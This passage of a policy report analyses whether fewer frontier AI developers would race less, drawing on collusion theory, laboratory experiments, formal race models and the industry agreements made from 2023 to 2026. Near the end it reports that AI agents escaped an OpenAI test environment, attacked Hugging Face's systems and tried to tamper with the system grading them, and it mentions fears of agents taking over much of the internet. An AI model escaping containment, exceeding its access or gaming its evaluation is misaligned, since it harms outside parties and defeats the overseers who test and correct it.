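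The sociologist Pamela Oliver objected that Olson's theory conflicts with research on real groups. Larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. That is a good reason to want many developers sharing the cost of safety research, but size helps less with a limit on the pace of AI development, which requires developers to hold back.

Olson saw that some benefits need far wider participation than others. Companies lobbying for a tax cut welcome new members but can succeed without a few of them. Companies trying to keep a price high need nearly everyone, because a company that stays out can keep selling more at the high price until it has taken the whole gain. That company can also demand a large reward for joining. Shared safety research is like lobbying. A limit on the speed of AI development is more like the price agreement, since a developer that stays out can take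 the customers and the lead that the others give up.

### The condition for keeping an agreement

In a simple model, the temptation to cheat grows with the number of companies. Suppose n equal companies earn a joint profit of π in each period that they all keep an agreement, so each receives π/n. A company that cheats takes all of π once. The others then stop cooperating, and nobody earns anything afterwards.

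The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. If δ is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents. Keeping the agreement for good is therefore worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(n(1 − δ))

Cheating is worth π. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

*Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) uses the same condition. The last column below converts this condition into time, assuming that future profit loses 30 per cent of its value for every year of delay.

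| Companies | Lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds | Longest that cheating can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 14 months |
| 5 | 0.8 | 7.5 months |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.5 months |

The time limit for noticing cheating shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of companies grows, so noticing it twice as fast makes up for having about twice as many members.

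The result assumes, among other things, that the companies are equal. If they aren't, a company with a share s of the joint profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep to the agreement, so the company with the smallest share is the most tempted to cheat.

The model also allows a company that cheats to take the entire market, which is why the temptation to cheat grows with the number of companies. If cheating could only double a company's profit, the lowest workable discount factor would be 0.5 for any number of companies. AI developers are closer to this case while chips are scarce, because none could serve all of its rivals' customers. Fonseca and Normann note that in some models where companies have limited capacity, adding companies even makes agreement easier.

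In the model, a period is the time the others take to notice cheating and respond. Their response must be permanent and leave the cheater with nothing, because a milder punishment deters less. The players also must not know in advance which period will be the last. If they did, they would all cheat in that period, because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Expecting that, they would also cheat in the period before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain end undermines cooperation less, but the more likely it is, the lower the discount factor.

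When the condition holds, an agreement could last, but the companies still have to settle on one and trust each other to keep it.

### Telling cheating from bad luck

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) argues that the main difficulty for colluding companies is finding out who has cheated. Rivals have to infer a secret price cut from the customers they lose, but companies also lose customers by chance.

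*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) explains why cheating is easier to detect in a small group, using an example in which 60 buyers each throw a die every week to choose among six sellers. Each seller expects ten sales a week but often makes fewer than eight even when nobody cheats. If it retaliates too soon, it may start a price war when nobody has cheated. With four sellers, each expects 15 sales, and the typical chance variation falls from 29 to 22 per cent of expected sales. With two sellers it is 13 per cent, so an honest seller can tell sooner whether low sales are due to cheating or chance.

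Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could win before its rivals became suspicious. In a market with 100 customers, 90 of whom normally stay with their supplier, a company with one rival could raise its sales by about 4 per cent. With four rivals it could take a little from each and gain about 22 per cent, and with nine rivals about 49 per cent. If the nine rivals pooled their information, the cheat's gain would fall to 29 per cent. A larger group can therefore recover some of the small group's advantage by sharing information.

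Stigler's own data gave only modest support to the idea that the number of competitors matters. Among 345 American radio stations, doubling the number of stations in a county was associated with advertising prices about 5 per cent lower, and even that difference could have been due to chance. Across 17 industries, he found no relation between concentration and profit unless the four largest companies made more than about 80 per cent of the output.

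### Small and large groups in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the number of companies while keeping everything else the same. In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had groups of two to five people play companies choosing how much to produce. Pairs sometimes held output down to keep the price up, while groups of four generally competed. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth later extended play to 1,200 rounds to test whether larger groups just needed more time. Pairs slowly learned to collude, but no group of four did so permanently.

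The players in those groups of four couldn't talk. Fonseca and Normann tested how much talking helps, using 168 students in groups of two, four, six and eight. In each round, every player named a price from 0 to 100, and whoever named the lowest won all 300 customers. Players who tied for the lowest price shared the customers. Production cost nothing, so competition should have driven the price to about zero. The groups first played 29 rounds in silence, then 24 more with a minute before each round to exchange nonbinding typed messages.

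| Companies | Average price without talking | Average price with talking | Gain from talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Small groups did better whether or not they could talk, but talking mattered more than group size. Eight companies that could talk kept prices slightly higher than two that couldn't. Groups of four gained the most from talking, since pairs already managed fairly well without it. There were only six groups of each size and their results varied widely, so among the groups that talked, only the difference between two and eight companies was statistically significant.

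The repeated-game condition predicts these results poorly. After the twentieth round of each phase, play continued with a probability of five sixths. With that probability as the discount factor, the condition implies that groups of up to six could sustain a high price, but not groups of eight. In fact, groups of four and six that did not talk failed to sustain one, while groups of eight that talked kept the price above 50. The silent groups seem to have lacked a way to agree on a plan and reassure one another, which the condition assumes they have.

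Small groups also recovered more often after an agreement broke down. Once the price had fallen below 99, pairs that could talk returned to the maximum of 100 in the next round 19 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for groups of eight.

Communication can keep helping a group after it ends. Fonseca and Normann let some groups of four talk at first, then stopped allowing it. These groups kept an average price of 67 once they could no longer talk, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. This is encouraging for developers who have only a short time to negotiate, although the result comes from just six groups.

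Records of real cartels don't show such a clear pattern. Fonseca and Normann cite several reviews that found no simple link between the number of companies in an industry and the likelihood of a cartel. They suggest that very small groups may not need a cartel, because they can keep prices high without the legal risk of talking. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) makes the same argument from a later experiment. If this is right, the number of formal agreements in an industry is a poor measure of how well its companies coordinate.

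These experiments suggest that being allowed to talk would help the five frontier developers more than having one or two fewer members in the group. But students playing for a few pounds had much less at stake than AI companies do, and each saw every rival's price after every round.

### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

AI developers know much less about one another. A price cut soon draws customers away from rivals, but extra research done in secret draws none away until the new model goes on sale, perhaps months after training ends. Under the table's assumptions, five developers would have to notice cheating within seven and a half months. The Grok 4-sized run in the earlier cost example takes less than half that time on 100,000 chips, so a developer could finish it and start another before anyone responded.

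Developers would also have to agree on what counts as cheating. Stigler expected collusion to be harder where the best joint policy is unclear, and gave "directions of research" as an example. A limit on capability research would be harder to specify than a price, which is a single number, because developers would first have to define capability research.

There are few frontier developers, but they differ in ways that affect whether they would keep an agreement. If OpenAI and Anthropic alone made an agreement, and their future profits were proportional to their third-quarter 2026 revenues, OpenAI would receive 37 per cent of the profits. It would then need a discount factor of at least 0.63 to keep to the agreement, compared with 0.5 for an equal partner. OpenAI is also losing far more money, which may make it less willing to wait for future profits. Google and Meta can wait longer because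 they have income from other businesses. An agreement has to suit its least patient member, and the number of developers doesn't indicate how patient that member is.

Repeated dealings are the condition most at risk from the technology itself. Developers release new models several times a year, which gives them many chances to reward or punish each other. But if one developer gained a lead that nobody could close, for example by using its best model to speed up its own research, the others would no longer have a way to punish it. If this possibility made future cooperation lose half its value each year, instead of 30 per cent, five developers would have less than four months to notice cheating. The danger is greatest when a developer is close to such a lead, which is also when many people would most want a slowdown.

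Finally, the theory depends on newcomers staying out. A slowdown weakens this condition because it gives followers time to catch up, and the group eventually has to admit those who do or be overtaken by them.

### How a safety agreement differs from price fixing

A price war between companies is good for their customers, whereas a race that makes AI less safe can harm both the developers and the public. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from this difference. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They ask when a company would develop AI carefully on the understanding that its rivals will do the same, and find five things that make this more likely:

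- The company trusts its rivals to be careful.
- It gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- It loses little if it is careful and its rivals aren't.
- It gains little by rushing while its rivals are careful.
- It loses a lot if everyone rushes.

Some invented numbers show how these interact. Suppose a developer values the outcome at 10 if both it and its only rival are careful, and at 4 if both rush. Being careful while the rival rushes is worth 0, and rushing while the rival is careful is worth 8. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful pays when

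10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two thirds. If being left behind were less painful, with a value of 2 instead of 0, a probability above one half would do. But if rushing past a careful rival were worth 12, no amount of trust would be enough in a single encounter. The developers would need repeated dealings or outside penalties.

Askell and colleagues do not include the number of developers among the five factors, and leave its effect as a question for further research. More rivals could, for example, make it harder for a developer to trust that all of them will be careful. Suppose a developer thinks each rival is 90 per cent likely to be careful, and that a single rival rushing would spoil the result. With one rival, its confidence is well above the two thirds it needs. With four rivals who decide independently, the chance that all of them are careful is 66 per cent,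 just below that threshold.

Askell and colleagues expect how close the race is to matter. When two developers are nearly level, a small cut in safety work can decide who leads, so each has more to gain by rushing and more reason to suspect the other of rushing. This complicates the usual advice about collusion, that similar companies agree most easily. Similar developers may settle on fair terms more easily but have more trouble keeping to them.

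The shared danger gives every developer a reason for restraint that companies fixing prices don't have. In the repeated-game model, let q be the chance that cheating causes a catastrophe in which the cheat loses its winnings, and assume that keeping the agreement carries no such risk. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/(n(1 − q))

For five developers, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe lowers the required discount factor from 0.8 to 0.75, and a 50 per cent chance lowers it to 0.6. The danger therefore has to be large to offset much of the temptation to cheat, and it only deters developers who believe in it. Askell and colleagues warn that a company that thinks the risks are small will see less reason to hold back, and that more cautious companies will therefore trust it less.

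If developers thought the danger large enough, each would expect to hurt itself by breaking the agreement, so nobody would need to enforce it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* analyses a problem of this kind, in which two developers want to prevent their future AI systems from fighting each other. Both lose if they fail to make the systems compatible, but each may prefer a different way of doing so. They could therefore fail to reach an agreement that both would have kept.

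A shared danger also makes punishment harder. Companies punish a price cut by cutting their own prices, which costs them some profit. If developers punished a cheat by racing again, they would bring back the danger they had agreed to avoid, so a cheat might reasonably expect to be forgiven. Fonseca and Normann discuss a similar theoretical worry, that companies that can talk will renegotiate instead of punishing, but report that experiments haven't shown this to do clear harm. Experiments on prices offer limited reassurance, though, because a breach that costs some profit is easier to survive than one that risks a catastrophe.

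Developers could reduce these problems by opening their work to one another in stages, as Askell and colleagues suggest, so that none gains much by cheating at any one stage and each has time to see whether the others reciprocate. They also propose joint safety research and outside rewards or penalties. Their examples of self-regulation suggest that penalties matter. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Askell and colleagues think this may be because the institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can punish operators who fall short.

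## Whether fewer developers race less

If developers can't agree on a limit, or nobody can enforce one, each has to choose its own speed. A small group could still be safer than a large one if having fewer rivals made each developer hurry less. Most formal models of the AI race support this idea, although in one of them two developers can be more reckless than three or more. Having only two developers isn't enough by itself to stop a race in any of the models.

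### Capability, safety and knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

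A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, and with n teams the chance of that is 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

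se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this gives a value above 1, teams take full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. Each team is then less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own victory would be.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster if enmity is 0.5:

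| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. Raising μ to 4 makes capability matter much more and makes every kind of race safer.

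Extra teams usually raise the risk. If teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions when the runner-up is close, and having more teams makes a close runner-up more likely. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

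Armstrong and colleagues warned that danger tends to grow as teams learn more about themselves and each other. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that this result depends on the earlier model's assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a higher score only improves the odds, and how much it does so depends on how decisive small leads are. States compete less if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut precautions to get ahead if they discover that they are close. Knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous overall only if small leads are highly decisive. In their main example, this happens once cutting safety by a tenth of its full range raises a state's chance of winning an even race from 50 to about 65 per cent.

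Secrecy can also provoke a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. For AI developers, this suggests that publishing test results is more likely to slow a race if a company that loses one round can still win the next.

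### How much each extra rival adds

Several AI companies can have dangerous AI systems at the same time. Gan's model allows for this, unlike the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A developer that spends a higher share reaches the end of the takeoff sooner but has less time to learn how to make its AI systems safe.

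The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. Its sum over the whole period is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. If V is 8 per cent, a month's delay by every developer reduces H by 0.08.

Suppose there are N equal developers and one of them considers arriving a month later than the rest. Its own models account for one Nth of the danger, so its delay reduces the cumulative hazard by only V/N. Against this, it has two costs:

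- It receives its profits a month later, which costs it a fraction r, the monthly discount rate.
- It is less likely to become the market leader, which costs it a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of what it expects to earn.

The Greek letter κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^κ. The letter π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the market leader as a prize. Each developer keeps an equal part of the rest, whoever wins. The developer accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the costs:

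V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the threshold that the value of a month has to exceed. An extra developer raises it because each developer is then responsible for a smaller part of the danger and has one more rival to take business from. Under a common rule, all developers slow down together, so none falls behind. The group also takes all of the danger into account, so the threshold is just r.

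Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month and κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds by about 2.5. The prize is worth three times what each developer keeps anyway, so π is 3/(3 + N).

| Developers | π | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 0.60 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
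| 4, racing | 0.43 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.50 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while applying a common rule to all three lowers it by 69 points. Adding a fifth developer doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, because four developers already spend the maximum possible on capability research.

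The reward for arriving first matters at least as much as the number of developers. If an early lead were half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe with three developers would be 49 per cent, slightly lower than the table's figure for two. If the prize didn't depend on speed at all, the chance would be 12 per cent.

The 18-month takeoff period and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to match. The row for three racing developers therefore mostly reflects these assumptions, and only the changes from it are results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it by 21 points, to 3.8 per cent.

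The table also assumes that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers, which implies that each new developer makes the others' models less dangerous. This is hard to believe, since a fourth company doesn't make the other three companies' models safer. Gan therefore tries a version in which the danger from each developer's models stays the same when others enter. The hurdle is then 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. It falls after three because each developer has a smaller chance of the prize and so less to gain from speed. Total risk still rises with every developer from one to five in Gan's calculations, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

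### When one developer slows down alone

Gan also considers the case where one of the three developers adopts the common rule's pace alone. Its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. They slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps anyway, where N is the number of developers. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two developers, any prize is enough. With three, the prize has to be more than three times what each keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. This is a strong argument for having fewer developers, because a company that slows down first is much more likely to be followed if it has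 only one rival.

Developers could also remove the incentive to race by immediately publishing all their capability findings. None could then get ahead of the others, and each developer's research would move the whole industry, including itself, towards danger. Gan finds that the hurdle would fall to r, as it does under a common rule. This works for any number of developers, but part of the incentive returns if they publish late or keep some research private. Foreign developers would also learn from the findings, an effect the model leaves out. Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which changes neither publication nor research shares and so leaves the hurdle unchanged.

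### The case that two is the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that adding rivals can make a race less reckless. In its model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful, but restrictions looser than some unknown level cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

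When N developers are evenly matched, one that slightly loosens its restrictions raises its chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N². This fraction is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. With many rivals, a small improvement seldom decides who wins. A single developer gains nothing from loosening its restrictions because it has no rivals.

A developer that goes further than the others causes all of the added danger, however many rivals it has. Developers in a larger group are less tempted to go further, and are therefore more careful. But each of them also expects a smaller prize, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe. Under Polborn's formula, two developers are more reckless than three only if the gain from winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. Most people would accept that condition if the catastrophe were human extinction, but it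 may not hold for a company that considers only its profits.

Polborn's comparison holds constant how much the most reckless developer wants to win, and that developer alone determines which levels of restraint can last. In practice, a larger group is more likely to include a very reckless developer. Even in a small group, an unrestricted race is always possible, because a developer gives up power without making anyone safer if it restrains itself and its rivals do not.

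Polborn and Gan disagree mainly because the developers in their models take different amounts of the danger into account. If each developer in Gan's model counted all the danger its own research adds, the number of developers would hardly affect the hurdle, which would be about 2.5 per cent for two developers, 2.8 for three, 2.7 for four and 2.5 for five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper also co-written by Polborn, supports the more common view. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each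 expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

The model's assumption that total resources are fixed fits chips better than money. While chip factories are full, some of the chips a new developer gets would otherwise have gone to others, but xAI raised capital that other developers would probably not have received. The model also implies that limiting chips could make the outcome less safe in a field that already has few firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but when there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring fewer competitors combined with more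 support for those that remain.

### Why two developers can still race

In the models so far, each developer chooses its speed or precautions once. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm can move at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only after the more advanced firm passes the threshold.

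Each firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What two firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

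Pacing here means advancing along the safety threshold, so 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets from racing. Multiplying it by α − β gives the extra growth in profits when both firms race. If the danger is smaller than this extra growth, both earn more by racing, and even merging would not slow them down. Between the cutoffs, both would earn more by pacing, but a firm whose rival will race anyway earns more by racing too. Above the upper cutoff, a firm gains from slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does.

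Firms can end up racing even when they gain very little by it. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm is slightly ahead. If its rival is sure to keep racing, the leader earns only 1.5 per cent less by pacing until the rival catches up than by racing from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both racing, although both would be better off pacing together. If safety research progressed faster, with g at 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing would be possible at much lower levels of danger.

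Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm can keep a new model private for six months and g is 0.5. It can race in secret and build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are working at full speed. Between the cutoffs, pacing can therefore last only if firms discover each other's progress soon enough. An evaluator working inside both companies would shorten the delay, but racing remains a possible outcome however short the delay is.

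Openness looks better here than in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues because the firms can use what they learn to respond to each other. The states in that model choose their precautions only once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that danger alone won't stop a race, however severe the catastrophe would be. In its model, the threat of catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the choice of when to deploy a risky AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that waits reduces the danger, because safety catches up in the meantime. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives a developer a reason to slow down only if it believes its own delay would make catastrophe less likely, which a developer far behind the leaders has little basis for thinking.

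### Races in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people raced in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 points, compared with the 0.6 to 2.4 points available per round. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might lose everything. This risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game.

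Players made the unsafe choice 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 players, they were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. They were also more likely to choose it when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

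These results fit the idea that developers rush when their rivals do. They can't show whether three people would race harder than two, because everyone played in pairs. Players also didn't have to weigh a catastrophe that would hurt them both, since a reckless winner lost only their own winnings.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of race with language models as players, in groups of up to five. In pairs, the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

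They then ran 180 races with three, four or five players, all of them OpenAI models. The rate of unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and it depended more on the model. In larger groups, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano did so at least 84 per cent of the time in every position.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues closely examined one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence about how companies would behave. The pricing experiments, in which pairs often held back and groups of four did not, remain better evidence on group size, though they didn't involve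 safety.

### Why the models disagree about numbers

In nearly all of these models, a developer that holds back bears the whole loss from doing so but shares the benefit with its rivals. Two rivals therefore tend to go faster than they would under a single owner, provided the danger is large enough that the owner would want to slow down. Merging all the developers into one removes this problem, as does a rule that they all follow. Going from five developers to two changes how strong the problem is but doesn't remove it.

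Whether that fall helps depends mostly on how the developers' risks combine. If accidents at different companies are independent, each extra developer adds another chance of an accident, as in Gan's version with a fixed danger per developer. Polborn's assumption suits a technology that, at a given level, is either safe for everyone or safe for nobody, so extra developers at that level add no danger. Frontier developers use broadly similar methods, so their risks are probably partly shared and partly independent.

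However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that developers are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are alike. They also find that competition can delay deployment, because a company may wait to learn from a rival's experience. A developer is more likely to wait if it loses little by arriving second.

The models give little reason to expect today's five frontier developers to slow down just because there are only five. In Gan's main scenario, five developers race as fast as four, and the pace drops only when the number falls to three or two. The chance of catastrophe is still about nine times as high with two developers racing as with three following a common rule. That ratio depends on assumed inputs, but the risk is also much lower under the common rule than under racing when Gan assumes a smaller danger or a longer takeoff period.

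## Agreements developers have made so far

AI companies have made joint promises since 2023, but they have never adopted anything like the common rule on capability research in Gan's model. They have shared information and agreed on standards for testing and oversight. In 2026, most of their leaders said they wanted to slow down.

| Date | Parties | What they promised or asked for | Kind of coordination |
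|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, to the White House | Tests before release, information about risks | Common standards and information sharing |
| July 2023 | Four companies, as the Frontier Model Forum | Joint safety research and good practice | Information sharing and common standards |
| May 2024 | 16 companies, in Seoul | Safety frameworks, with a point at which each would stop | Common standards, with a conditional limit on speed |
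| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees | Tools for slowing development later | Request for the means to limit speed |
| 12 September 2026 | Leaders of four companies | Slower development | Support for a limit on speed, without terms |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies, at the White House | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Common standards |
| 5 December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Secrecy about a discovery, faster repairs to their own systems | Information sharing |

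### Promises from 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to tell governments and one another about risks, and to protect their models' parameters from theft, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did. Eight more companies joined in September, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so even this part of the commitments was legally binding for only about 15 months.

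Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the six members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The forum can't inspect or punish its members, and unlike the American nuclear industry's institute, it has no regulator backing it.

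Two of its members, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further on their own in August 2025 by testing each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models readily helped with simulated plans for terrorist attacks and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time in a test of whether they made false statements. The tests caused both companies some embarrassment but did not require either to slow its development.

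The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the closest developers have come to agreeing to limit their pace. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

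The large American signatories had published frameworks by February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) described such commitments as often vague and thinly justified, but defended them as first versions that companies could test and improve. He later went to work for Anthropic. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every developer reserved that right, the least careful one could free all the others from their commitments by releasing such a model.

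### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped a closed OpenAI test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight add that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which drew well over 1,100 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone at once. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor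 is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They signed as individuals, so the letter did not commit any company to anything that others could verify. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that the world might have to control the speed of AI "at some point in the future", according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Zuckerberg wrote the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control were more dangerous, although his chief scientist had signed. Counting companies hides disagreements within them, and an agreement between five chief executives may not reflect what their researchers think.

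One signatory, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Most proposals that summer still gave the government the main role. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested an international standards body for new models. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella backed the idea. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how it would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the result.

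### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wrote his September essay because AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and because he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the July incident could take over much of the internet. He asked companies to keep training their models but improve them more slowly, and set out three steps.

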